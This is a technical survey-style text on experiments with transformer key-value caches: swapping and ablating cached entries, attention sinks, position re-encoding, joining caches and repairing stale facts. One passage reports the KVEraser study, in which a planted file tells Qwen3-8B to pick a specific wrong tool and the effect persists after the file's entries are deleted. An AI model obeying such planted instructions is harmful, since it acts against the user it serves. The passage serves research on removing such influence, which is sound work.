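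A key also needs a query that matches it, and the query is not in the cache. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues retrained only the word vectors of a small model, so that "pleasant" would retrieve the label stored with "wonderful". The original model did this correctly 36% of the time. They then copied states from the retrained model into the original. The new keys raised its accuracy to 51% and the new queries raised it to 62%, but together they raised it to 100%. The new values left it at 36%. Swapping only the keys would have shown less than a quarter of the improvement, because the old queries did not fully match the new keys.

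### The same image, through different heads

Even attention heads that use the same cached entries can differ in whether the keys or the values matter. Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images as well as text. The model turns an image into tokens, which have cached keys and values just as text tokens do. Each test image had four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The question was, for instance, "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor image had the same shapes in a different order, with different letters.

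When the model processes the word "star", a few heads in its middle layers compare the requested shape with the image. Gandikota and colleagues gave eight of these heads the donor image's keys. In 83.1% of cases, the model chose the panel where the star was in the donor image, but answered with the letter in that panel of the recipient image. In a separate test, they gave 16 such heads the donor image's values instead, and the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases.

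A largely different set of 32 heads retrieves the letter just before the model answers. When these heads received the donor image's values, the model gave the donor's letter for the chosen panel 93.7% of the time. So the image's keys determined which panel the first group of heads selected, and its values determined which letter the second group retrieved.

The values that the first group receives carry the location of the selected panel. The panels are in the same places in both images, so swapping these values left that information unchanged. Swapping keys had little effect in the ball problems for much the same reason.

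The image's keys also affect how the model works through a list. When several panels contain the requested shape, the model names their letters from left to right. Gandikota and colleagues took a partly written list and, at its last letter, gave the matching heads the keys of a slightly different image, in which that letter was one panel further to the right. The model then skipped the next matching panel in 84.2% of cases, and never did so when random heads received these keys.

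These interventions are narrower than an edit to the cache because the experimenters recalculated the scores only for the chosen heads, at one token. Overwriting the stored keys would have affected every head that shares them, including heads that fetch the letter, at every later token. The results show what particular heads take from the stored keys and values, but a real cache edit could not separate these effects as well.

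### Pairs that no ordinary run produces

A model computes the key and the value at each position from the same residual vector, so no ordinary run would pair a donor's value with a recipient's key. The objection that partial swaps show what a model can do rather than what it normally does therefore applies even more strongly to swapping keys and values separately.

*SCIT* acknowledges that these states are artificial, so it limits its conclusions. If swapping only the values succeeds, the donor's values are sufficient when the recipient's keys determine the attention. If swapping only the keys fails, the keys are not sufficient by themselves, but they may still be important in normal use. *SCIT* also compares the split swaps with whole-entry swaps, with freely generated answers and with the corruption test, and relies on all of these together.

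This is a good defence of the main result. In CODI-GPT2, swapping in the donor's whole entries worked exactly as often as swapping in its values alone and raised the target answer by almost the same amount, so the mismatched key-value pairs did not create the effect. But although each whole entry was natural on its own, the entries came from the donor's problem and followed a prompt about the recipient's, a combination that no ordinary run would produce either.

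The image experiments strengthen the objection. Gandikota and colleagues replaced the queries and image keys of ten heads with the donor's but kept the recipient's values, and the model switched to the donor's panel in 95.0% of cases. When they also replaced the values, so that all three came from the same run, the figure fell to 82.6%. Mixing parts from two runs can therefore transfer a choice better than taking all three from the donor, so a high score for a split swap may overstate the effect of the donor's whole state.

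Another approach keeps each key with its value and varies the donor instead. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, did this with a small transformer that converts numbers between bases. Given a number, a base and a digit position, it returns the digit at that position. For 255 in base 16 at position 0, it returns 15. At every layer, they replaced the key and value that the answer positions receive from the digit-position token with the donor's. No answers changed when the donor had a different number or base, but when it had a different digit position, the model gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The experiment identifies the information that passes along this route, but it cannot show whether the key or the value carries it.

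## Removing cached entries and moving them to other positions

Besides replacing a cached entry with another, a researcher can remove it and test whether the model still works without it. Researchers call this ablation, but the word covers several operations, which give different results even in the three-token example. Some of these operations can also break a model for reasons unrelated to the information in the entry.

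### Deleting, zeroing and replacing an entry

The example has scores of 2, 1 and 0, values of 1, 5 and 3, and an output of 2.159. The table shows six ways to ablate the second entry. The last two rows use the donor run from the previous section.

| Change to the second entry | Its score | Its value | Its weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 0.245 | 2.159 |
| Delete it | | | | 1.238 |
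| Set its key to zero | 0 | 5 | 0.107 | 1.639 |
| Set its value to zero | 1 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.935 |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 1.107 |
| Replace it with the average of the two runs | 2 | 7 | 0.468 | 3.937 |
| Replace it with the donor's entry | 3 | 9 | 0.705 | 6.713 |

Deletion takes the token's exponential, 2.718, out of the softmax. The other two exponentials stay the same but now sum to 8.389 instead of 11.107, so both of their weights grow by the same factor. *PeekKV* (2026), which concerns methods for shrinking caches, proves the general rule: deleting a token with weight $\alpha_j$ multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-\alpha_j)$. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses the same rule to calculate the head's new output. If $o$ is the old output and $o_{-j}$ the new one, then

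$$o_{-j}=\frac{o-\alpha_j v_j}{1-\alpha_j},\qquad o_{-j}-o=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o-v_j).$$

In the example, the weight term in the second equation is 0.324 and the difference is −2.841, so the output falls by 0.921. The equation also shows that removing a token doesn't change the head's output if the token's value equals that output, even if the token receives most of the head's attention.

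Setting the token's value to zero does not change the attention weights. The token still receives 24.5% of the attention but adds nothing to the output, so the output shrinks to 0.935. This is the numerator of the first equation without the division.

Setting the key to zero doesn't stop later tokens from attending to the entry. A zero key gives a score of 0 with every query, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the second token keeps a weight of 0.107. If its original score had been negative, zeroing the key would have increased its weight.

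Deleting or zeroing an entry creates a state that ordinary text rarely or never produces. Replacing the entry with an average over many runs keeps what those runs have in common, such as how much attention the position usually gets. But an average of several entries may not resemble any of them, and its effect isn't the average of their effects. The two runs in the table output 2.159 and 6.713, which average 4.436, but the averaged entry gives 3.937 because the softmax is not linear.

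Matched replacement swaps in an entry from a run of the same type that differs in the information being tested. The corruption test in *SCIT* used this method on the grounds that entries from another arithmetic problem leave the cache in a more normal state than zeros do. The method is conservative because the replacement supplies everything the two problems share, so a test can miss how much the model needs that shared information. As a check, Li replaced all the entries after a certain point with those from a different prompt that led to the same decision. This moved the result by only 2% to 4% of the distance between the two possible decisions. Mixing two caches therefore did little harm in itself, so a large effect from entries taken from a prompt with the opposite decision was probably due to the decision.

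An ablation also needs a control for the amount removed. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed certain directions from models' hidden states during text generation, and accuracy collapsed. When they removed the same number of other directions with equally large activity, accuracy stayed near normal. They did not delete cached entries, but an experiment that does could use a similar control by deleting the same number of other entries that receive about as much attention.

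### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that attracts a large share of attention whatever its content. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the standard explanation, which is that softmax weights have to add up to 1. When a head's query doesn't match any token strongly, its attention still has to go somewhere, and an early token is convenient because every position can attend to it.

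The first token suits this role because of the causal mask. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first token, but it never receives information from any of them. By causal prefix invariance, its cached entries are the same in every prompt that starts with that token, so any damage from deleting them can't be due to lost information about the rest of the prompt.

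Suppose a sink with a score of 5 and a value of 0 comes before the three tokens of the example. The exponential of its score is 148.4, which gives it 93% of the attention weight and reduces the head's output from 2.159 to 0.150. Deleting the sink returns the output to 2.159, more than 14 times what the later layers would normally receive. Setting its key to zero is almost as disruptive, raising the output to 1.981. Setting its value to zero has no effect, because the value was already zero.

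*Sink-Aware Pruning* reports that removing sinks can severely hurt models that generate one token at a time. It does little harm to masked diffusion language models, which fill in and refine a text over several steps, perhaps because their sinks move from step to step. According to *BellowsKV* (2026), nearly every method for deleting cached entries now keeps the first few positions, following the work on the StreamingLLM system that identified the problem.

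If a researcher deletes the first sentence of a system prompt from the cache and the model starts to produce nonsense, the cause may be the loss of the attention sink at the first token, not the loss of the sentence's instructions. She can instead keep the first few entries and delete the rest of the sentence, or replace the sentence with one from a matched run. Keeping the first token isn't always enough, though. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that models that process images also have sinks at visual tokens that carry little information, so it makes sense to measure how much attention each entry receives before removing it.

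Sinks can also distort experiments on attention heads. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by how much ablating each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, were ones in which every query attended to the first token. Excluding only heads that already gave this token their largest weight wasn't enough, because other heads were still turning into sinks. The paper therefore also excluded heads whose attention to the first token rose for every query between two stages of training.

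### What deletion leaves in later entries

Dropping a token from the cache removes its own entry for every later query, but downstream entries can still contain information from that token. *BellowsKV* describes a dropped token as gone for every later query, a common view that covers only the token's own entry.

In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) describe an example they found while building software that reuses cached documents. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a prompt that began "My name is" and a surname, followed by a document. They kept only the entries for the later segment, which did not contain the name, and used them in a new prompt that asked for it. The model produced the right name in at least one of three attempts for 35 of 100 surnames, and never did so when the original prompt had contained no name. The text that followed the name during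 caching asked the model to recall it, which probably made later tokens' entries more likely to store it. The result therefore shows that names can leak, but it is a poor guide to how often they do in normal use.

Instructions can survive deletion in the same way. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B tasks that required picking a software tool. An inserted file told the model to pick a specific wrong one, and the test used only cases where it obeyed. They then deleted the file's entries and moved the later ones up to close the gap, correcting their positions. The model still failed to pick the right tool in 72 of 100 cases, and in 53 of those 72 (73.6%) it picked the tool named in the deleted file.

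Another test by Li and colleagues produced an even lower score, but it is weaker evidence that deleted content survives. A long text contained two sentences that gave different "magic numbers" for the same name, and they deleted the cached entries of the earlier sentence. Llama-3.1-8B then gave exactly the remaining number in 0% to 3% of cases, compared with 100% after recomputing everything that followed the deletion. In the errors they inspected, however, the model often gave the remaining number along with others that matched neither sentence. The deletion had disrupted the model's search for numbers, but the deleted number had not necessarily survived. A drop in accuracy after deletion can therefore come from surviving content or from general damage, and distinguishing the two requires examining the wrong answers.

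Recomputing all the text after the deleted part removes its influence completely, but takes longer the more text there is. Recomputing only the 15% right after the deletion still left 58 failures in the tool test, and recomputing the last 15% left 45. KVEraser instead trains a small add-on to generate substitute entries for the deleted part, and leaves all later entries unchanged. The training rewards substitutes that make the model respond as if it had never seen the deleted text, which reduced the failures to 14. The substitutes counteract the old content without removing it from the later entries, so someone with access to the cache might still recover it.

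### Removing the entries of earlier reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and its entries can fill most of the cache. Engineers often delete some of these entries to save memory, and the results show how much a model depends on its earlier steps. *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) found that accuracy collapsed suddenly rather than gradually as the cache shrank. It attributes this to early steps establishing variables and partial results that the model may need hundreds of tokens later, at unpredictable moments.

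*Random Attention* (2026) traces much of the damage to the loss of the prompt. When every method keeps the prompt, most of the difference between selecting the other entries carefully and selecting them at random disappears. The model repeats results in its reasoning, and different heads keep different copies, so a random selection usually preserves enough of what the model needs. The two findings are compatible if at least one copy of most results survives a moderate cut but not a severe one. When deleting an entry does no harm, the reason may be only that the cache held another copy of the same information.

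Deleting some entries can improve a model's performance. *Think Clearly* (2025) periodically gives a model a short prompt to stop thinking and summarise, uses that prompt to identify redundant reasoning tokens, and deletes their entries. It reports gains in both performance and efficiency.

A model that loses a partial result can also work it out again. *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* notes that heavy deletion makes models write longer reasoning, so the final answer may be right even though the deleted entries mattered. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) controls for this by recording a complete chain of reasoning from an unmodified run and giving the same text to every version of the model, each with its own reduced cache. Any difference between the versions must then come from the cached states.

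In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that later cache entries retain information from deleted reasoning. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each. When a summary is complete, the software deletes the block's entries but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. To test whether the summary's entries held information beyond its words, the researchers discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone, leaving the summaries' wording unchanged. This lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems from 66.1% to 50.8%.

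The loss of block content is the natural explanation for the drop, but it may not be the only cause. The recomputed entries also differed from those the model used in training, where summaries had always attended to their blocks.

In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues put a random five-digit code into one block of an existing chain of reasoning and trained a small network to read its digits from the summaries' cached entries. The network recovered 65.2% of the digits from that block's summary in an 8-billion-parameter model and 71.2% in a 32-billion-parameter one, although the summary's words had nothing to do with the code. It also recovered 26.7% and 23.0% from the next summary, which could not attend to the block, compared with 10% by chance. Its accuracy on a summary from before the block was exactly chance, as it must be under the causal mask.

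The code must have reached the later summary through other entries. In the 8B model, the later summary's entries gave 10.8% at the fourth layer and 26.5% at the last. This increase fits an indirect route, because information moves up at least one layer each time it passes from one token to another. The network's success proves that the digits were present, but not that the model used them.

*AbridgeKV* (2026) uses the same effect deliberately. After each block of 512 reasoning tokens, a few special "pause" tokens attend to the block, and the software then deletes the block's cache entries. During training, the model learns to store the information it will need later in the pause tokens' entries.

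### How position enters the key

Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the sequence of positions, which is harmless in itself. But keys may need correction when entries change position, either to close the gap or for use in another prompt.

Rotary position encoding divides each key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It turns the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position, and does the same with the query. If a pair turns by $\theta$ per position, its contribution to the score for a query $q$ at position $t$ and a key $k$ at position $p$ is

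$$\big(R(\theta t)\,q\big)\cdot\big(R(\theta p)\,k\big)=q\cdot R\big(\theta(p-t)\big)\,k,\qquad R(\varphi)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\varphi&-\sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi&\cos\varphi\end{pmatrix},$$

before the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$. Only the distance between the two positions matters, so moving all the entries and the new query by the same amount changes nothing.

Take a key of length 1 that turns by 0.1 radian per position. If the unrotated key is (1, 0), the cache stores it at position 5 as (0.878, 0.479). Suppose someone now moves the entry to position 15, where a later query, also of length 1, would match it perfectly if the key were (0.071, 0.997). The product with the correct key would be 1. With the old key it is 0.878 × 0.071 + 0.479 × 0.997, or about 0.54, which is the cosine of the ten-position error of 1 radian. Turning the stored key by the missing angle corrects the error:

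$$k_{\text{new}}=R\big(\theta\,(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})\big)\,k_{\text{old}} .$$

Rotating (0.878, 0.479) by 1 radian gives (0.071, 0.997), which restores the perfect match. The value needs no correction because the model never rotated it. Ikeda and colleagues get the same result by storing keys unrotated and rotating each key for its new position every time they reuse it.

A real key has many such pairs, and each turns at its own speed. An error of ten positions scrambles the fast pairs but barely affects the slow ones, so a misplaced key can still partly work. Averaging keys from different positions can shorten the result. Two keys of length 1 that point 1 radian apart have an average of length 0.88, and keys spread evenly around the circle average to zero, which is equivalent to zeroing the key.

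### Joining caches

Position errors are most likely when someone builds two caches separately and joins them end to end, because both start from position 0. *Knowledge Packs* tested this with 200 questions that required a model to connect two passages. Qwen3-8B answered 84.0% correctly when it processed both passages in one pass and 78.0% when the experimenters joined two separate caches. It answered 84.5% correctly when it loaded the first passage's cache before processing the second passage, so that the second passage's positions continued from the end of the first.

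*Knowledge Packs* attributes the six-point loss to wrong positions, but its test doesn't isolate their effect. The third condition corrected the positions and also let the second passage's tokens attend to the first. By causal prefix invariance, this is ordinary prefill in two steps, so it was bound to match the single pass, and the half-point difference amounts to one question. Separating the two causes would have required joining the independent caches with corrected keys.

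Li did make that correction. The model first processes a "skill" in isolation, such as a refund policy or a tool description. Li then rotates the skill's keys to their new positions, leaves its values unchanged and inserts the entries into another prompt's cache. Li compared the result with a full recomputation using the cosine similarity of the next-token scores, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are proportional. The similarity ranged from 0.90 to 0.999 across twelve models. In one test, omitting the rotation reduced the agreement of decisions with full recomputation from 0.78 to 0.18.

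Even with correct positions, there is an error where the two caches meet. The model processed the first tokens of the inserted text with nothing before them, so they could not attend to the text that now precedes them. They may also have served as attention sinks, a role that the start of the whole prompt already fills. Recomputing a few tokens at the boundary, with the preceding cache in place, repairs this. For a block of stored facts about a user in Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing a single token raised the similarity from 0.94 to 0.994.

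A similarity this high doesn't guarantee the same text. When models reasoned at length from inserted facts, their chains of reasoning agreed with those from a full recomputation in only 31% to 78% of cases, although accuracy was comparable. Very small differences in the scores were enough to make the text diverge, as with the rounding errors described earlier.

The method also depends on what the cache keeps. Some Gemma models have layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the standard software discards older entries from those layers' caches. This broke longer insertions. Li fixed the problem by keeping all the entries and using the attention mask to enforce the window. There is no similar fix for the recurrent layers of hybrid models.

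Separate processing does the most damage when one text is needed to interpret another. Li gave Llama-3.1-8B a memory in which one line named the setting that governed a request and another line gave that setting's value. Decisions agreed with a full recomputation in 76% of 80 cases when both lines were in the same block, but in only 46% when they were in separately processed blocks. In a test on Mistral-7B, splitting two unrelated facts this way caused a drop of only 4 points. The model can combine unrelated facts when it answers, but in the Llama test the second block had never attended to the line that made it relevant.

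Ikeda and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-OSS-120B when they corrected the positions but didn't repair the cache where the texts joined. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers. On questions about single research papers, reused and recomputed caches both scored 0.42. On three sets of questions that required several documents, reuse lowered the scores from 0.71 to 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.50 and from 0.61 to 0.40. Leaving out the irrelevant documents narrowed these gaps but didn't close them. The questions in *Knowledge Packs* also required the model to connect two passages, so some of its six-point loss may come from the missing attention between the texts, which rotating the keys can't restore.

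## Changing a fact in the cache after later tokens have read it

Correcting a passage, like deleting one, can leave the old content in the entries of later tokens. Suppose a customer-service model has processed a rule that it may cancel only pending orders, then an order with the status "pending", then many other instructions. Now the order ships. The cache entries before the status are still valid, and the new status is only a token or two. The update that takes the least compute would be to compute new entries for the status and keep the rest of the cache. Li tested this and found that the model still acts on the old status.

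### Four caches for one order

Li compared four caches at the point where the model chooses its next action. The correct action is now to deny the cancellation. The score is the recovery fraction, with the stale cache as the recipient and a clean prefill of the new text as the donor.

| Cache | Entries of the status | Entries after it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | old | old | 0 |
| Status refreshed | new | old | about 0 |
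| Everything after it recomputed | new | new | 1.0 |
| Clean prefill | new | new | 1 |

The first and last scores are fixed by definition. The third cache also had to score 1, because recomputing everything after a corrected status repeats the clean prefill. The informative score is therefore the one for refreshing only the status, which was −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero in most of the other models.

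In the prompt that Li published in full, a customer asks for a refund, and the account's role changes from "verified_admin" to "suspended_user". A rule requires the model to pass on any request from a suspended user. The role takes up two of the prompt's approximately 958 tokens. On eight tasks with rules of this kind, Qwen3-8B gave the correct action a probability of 0.00, both with the stale cache and after the changed fact's entries were replaced with new ones.

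According to Li, the model computes the consequence of the status during prefill. Tokens after the status attend to both the status and the rule, and some of them store the resulting decision in their own keys and values. Li calls these entries "notes". When the model answers, the last token attends to the notes and makes little use of the status itself. It reads the notes mostly through a few attention heads in late layers. Patching the outputs of the twelve most important heads transferred 72% to 82% of the decision in four models, while patching twelve random heads transferred almost none.

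### What the later entries contain

The later entries might hold only extra copies of the changed fact, which the model would not check against the rule until it answers. To test this, Li kept the fact the same and inverted the rule. The account's role was always "verified_admin", and the rule named one role whose requests the model must pass on rather than carry out. The model therefore had to pass the request on if the rule named "verified_admin" and carry it out if the rule named "suspended_user". The two prompts differed in one token.

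Copying the cache entries for all tokens after the changed one from one run to the other transferred the whole decision, with a recovery of 0.998 to 1.009 in three models. Copying only the changed token's entries transferred none of it (−0.007 to 0.007). The role was the same in both runs, so copies of the role can't explain the change.

This control doesn't rule out that the later entries could hold a copy of the role named in the rule, which did change. Li's matched replacement, described earlier, makes that unlikely. It took later entries from a prompt with the same decision but a different account role and a different role in the rule, and these entries hardly moved the result. If the model had compared a copied rule with the recipient's own role, the decision would have reversed.

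In the next control, Li tested how widely the model stores the decision. Li ranked the later tokens by how far each one moved the decision when copied alone, then copied the top eight together. Those eight recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, while eight random later tokens recovered at most 0.035. In the example Li describes, the most influential tokens were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the instructions about the form of the answer.

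In the other two model families, Gemma-2 and Mistral, the decision was much less concentrated. The top eight tokens recovered about 0.95, but eight random tokens recovered 0.48 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.53 in Mistral-7B. These models were given a different task, choosing between cancelling and denying, which may explain part of the difference. Li's claim that a few specific tokens carry the decision fits the first three models better than these two.

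Li also inserted a false conclusion into a consistent cache by leaving the fact in place and replacing the later entries with those from a run that had reached the opposite decision. All five models followed the inserted entries, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02. This confirms that the later entries are sufficient to set the decision. It is not independent evidence, because refreshing the status alone creates the same mismatch, with the fact pointing to one action and the later entries to the other.

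The main result held in all four families, though not equally well. Refreshing the fact alone recovered 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 in Mistral-7B, with 18 test cases each. Li's claim that a fact's own entries account for less than 1% of the decision is therefore too strong for Mistral.

Two other groups found old conclusions in later entries by different methods. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) gave Qwen3-8B one sentence stating that register S was online and a later one stating only that register M mirrored S. They removed the first sentence's entries from the cache, kept the second's, and asked for the state of M. Then they repeated the test with S offline in the first sentence. Where the model's answers differed between the two runs, they matched the removed state in 99 cases and contradicted it in none. In a second set of 256 pairs, the answers differed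 in only 131, so a later entry doesn't always pass on what the model took from the earlier text.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Positions Are Not Facts* that the old conclusions can also be useful. They built 600 short histories in which an update replaces an earlier fact. In one, the creator of the character Abe Sapien changes from Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. They stopped the model from attending to the old record, then asked it who employs the creator, once according to the update and once according to the earlier records.

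With the later entries unchanged, Qwen3-32B answered 82.3% of the questions about the past correctly, although it could no longer attend to the records that linked the question to the answer. Recomputing the later entries with the old records hidden lowered this to 44.8% and raised accuracy on current facts from 84.2% to 95.7%. Across three models, recomputation lowered accuracy about the past by 19.8 to 41.3 points. Moving the existing entries to close the gap left by the old records changed that accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so the loss came from the entries' new contents, not their new positions.

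### When refreshing the fact is enough

Without written reasoning, the refreshed fact had no effect on Qwen3-8B's decision. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the same edit fully recovered the decision. A model that answers immediately can pick up the new value only at the last position, where it relies on the downstream entries. Reasoning adds many new positions, each with its own queries. If one of them attends to the refreshed fact, the model can write the new value out as text, which creates fresh entries that later tokens can use when they apply the rule.

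The model then reasons for longer, which offsets some of the computation that the edit saves. In one recorded case, Qwen3-8B wrote 249 tokens of reasoning with a clean cache and 926 after the edit, and chose the correct action both times. With the stale cache, it wrote 269 tokens and treated the suspended user as an administrator. In a larger test on stored facts about users, refreshing a single token led to the right decision 92% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B and at least 98% of the time in three larger Qwen3 models. Reasoning does not guarantee the right decision in every model, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a written correction to the prompt worked significantly better than refreshing the fact.

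Refreshing the fact also works better when the question asks for it almost word for word. Li found a recovery of 0.25 to 0.63 in such lookups, without any reasoning. The model has nothing to work out in advance, so the last token can copy the value directly from its entry. Recovery stays below 1, probably because some later tokens hold copies of the old value. When the model had to combine two facts, or when the rule appeared in conversational language, recovery dropped back to nearly zero (−0.012 to 0.054).

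The results for Llama-3.1-70B fit Li's account less well. When the model answered without reasoning, refreshing only the changed fact recovered 0.55 of the decision. Also recomputing 16 later tokens raised this to 0.84, and recomputing all the later tokens raised it to 0.94. Li presents this as the same mechanism, even though refreshing the fact's own entries was enough to recover more than half of the decision. The model's size may not explain the difference, because this test, unlike the main ones, placed the fact in a separately processed block of memory.

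*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Li's, because the answer appears to depend entirely on the fact's own position. The prompt was "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", and a second version had "Rocky" instead. Copying the residual stream at the position of "Pepper" into the "Rocky" run recovered 1.00 of the difference between the two answers, while copying it at "dog" in the question recovered 0.00.

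The two findings are compatible because Jumle made the change during the forward pass, so later tokens could still incorporate "Pepper" into their own entries. The experiment therefore resembles Li's third cache, in which every entry after the fact is new. Full recovery was almost guaranteed in the lowest layers, since the name was the only difference between the prompts. The more informative result is that recovery stayed at 1.00 until late in the network. In Qwen3.5-2B it dropped sharply at block 19 of 24, presumably because later tokens had already read the name by then.

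Jumle's question was also a near-verbatim lookup, so the name's own entries should matter more than the order status did. Blocking the answer position from attending to the name in the last five layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B removed 59% of the name's effect. Jumle attributes the rest to other tokens that had taken in information about the name. Overwriting only the finished entries of "Pepper" would therefore probably have given a partial recovery, as in Li's lookups, but Jumle did not try it. The evidence is thin because Jumle tested only seven facts and two small models.

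### Repairing the cache

The simplest repair is to add a line of text and leave the stale cache unchanged. Li appended a notice that the role had changed to "suspended_user" and that this overrode any earlier value. Qwen3-8B then made all eight decisions correctly, with about 12% of the processing needed to rerun the whole prompt. The old conclusion is still in the cache, but the notice adds entries that contain the new value. Cai and Cai also found that an explicit update overrode the stored state in all 96 tests.

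A notice has to supply the new value, and forceful wording doesn't help. When Li told the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate, the probability of the right action fell from about 1.0 to 0.81. In Li and colleagues' KVEraser experiments, telling a model to ignore a passage without giving it a replacement was unreliable, especially in long texts.

The alternative is to recompute some of the later entries. Li tried recomputing the fact plus the later tokens that most affected the decision. A full repair took about four such tokens in Qwen3-8B but more than 64 in Qwen3-4B, so Li calls the method unreliable.

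Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, looked for a better way to choose the tokens. They placed a made-up record in about 5,000 tokens of unrelated text. For a direct question, the edit changed the answer itself, such as a registry value. For a derived question, the edit changed a name's alias from A to B. A table just after the alias gave a value for each, for instance 4471 for A and 8730 for B, so the edit changed the right answer from 4471 to 8730 without changing the table.

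Each repair recomputed the edited words and a set number of later tokens, and the model then processed the question afresh. For direct questions, every way of choosing the later tokens recovered 0.98 to 1.00 of the margin between the old and new answers. This is higher than in Li's lookups, perhaps because there the question itself was part of the stale text. For derived questions, the choice of tokens made a great difference:

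| Tokens recomputed besides the edit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next 8 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The next 32 | 0.993 | 1.007 | 0.937 |
| 32 at random | 0.078 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 32 with the most attention from the question | 0.533 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| The next 32, with the table 250 tokens further on | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 32 at the moved table | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

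Recomputing randomly chosen tokens comes close to refreshing the edit alone, and its low scores independently support Li's main finding. Recomputing the 32 tokens right after the edit recovered at least 0.94 of the margin, and 95% to 100% of the written answers gave the new value. This took 31 to 35 milliseconds, about a fifteenth as long as a full prefill.

The jump between 8 and 32 tokens reflects the length of the record. The table typically continued for 24 tokens after the edit in Llama and 28 in Qwen, so a shorter window ended before the table did. Mistral splits the same text into more tokens and needed a larger window to reach 1.00.

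Moving the table 250 tokens away made the same window almost useless, because the window ended long before the table. Placing the window on the table recovered 0.90 in Qwen but only 0.43 in Llama and 0.64 in Mistral. The Llama figure covers only about a third of the test items, because the model failed on the others even with a clean prefill.

The size of an entry's change is also a poor guide to which distant entries need repair. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that after an edit, the similarity between stale and clean values was 0.68 to 0.75 near the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end of the text. Yet compared with restoring only the clean entries near the edit, also restoring those in the distant blocks that received the most attention raised the share of continuations that exactly matched a clean run by 10 to 14 percentage points. Restoring the same number of randomly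 chosen distant blocks instead gave no consistent gain.

### Copying clean entries and recomputing them

Mao and colleagues also ranked tokens as an interpretability researcher would, by copying in each token's entries from a clean prefill and measuring the effect on the answer. They then repaired the top eight in two ways. Copying the clean entries recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the margin. Recomputing the same eight tokens inside the stale cache recovered 0.21 in Llama and about 0.01 in the other two models, and it did worse than copying on all 167 test items.

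Nakamura (2026), in *A 32-Token Cache Repair Can Still Miss the Answer*, illustrates the cause with three stored numbers. The first is 2, the second is three times the first (6), and the third is one more than the second (7). If someone changes the first number to 5 and recomputes only the third, the third is still 7 because the second is still 6. Copying in the correct value, 16, makes the result look right, but recomputing the third number changes it back to 7. It stays 16 only if the second number is also recomputed, giving 15.

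The same reasoning applies to the cache. Let $c_i$ stand for all the clean entries of token $i$, $s_i$ for its stale ones and $x_i$ for its text. A token's entries depend on its text and on the entries before it, so after a repair the cache holds

$$c_i=F(x_i;\,c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}),\qquad r_i=\begin{cases}F(x_i;\,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}) & \text{if token } i \text{ is recomputed,}\\ s_i & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

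Entries before the edit are the same in both caches. If the repair covers the edit and every token up to $i$, each recomputed entry depends only on correct ones, so $r_i=c_i$. Recomputing an unbroken stretch after the edit therefore gives the same result as copying in clean entries, apart from rounding. Mao and colleagues found a difference of less than 0.02 between the two methods for the adjacent window. If the repair skips a token $j$, every recomputed entry after it depends on the stale $s_j$, which can bring back the old conclusion.

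A transplant shows where clean information can change the answer. The copied entries already include the results of computation at earlier tokens, even tokens whose own entries are still stale in the recipient. Recomputation has to produce those results again from the recipient's cache. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the tokens with the largest effect under transplant were scattered, so recomputing only those tokens skipped the steps in between. This may also explain why the number of tokens that Li had to recompute varied so much between models.

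A repair can still work when there is a gap between the edit and the recomputed text, as Qwen's 0.90 at the moved table shows. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, found the same in KVEraser's magic-number test, where one of two sentences about the same name is deleted. They scored the remaining tokens by their similarity to the question and recomputed 2% of the text after the deletion. When they used these scores to choose whole passages, five models gave the exact answer in 89.6% to 100% of cases. Choosing the highest-scoring single tokens instead lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

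The passages that Yu and colleagues recomputed could still use stale entries from earlier text. But the remaining sentence contains the full number, so the model can interpret it without the deleted sentence. In the alias test, by contrast, the table contains two values, and only the edited record determines which one applies.

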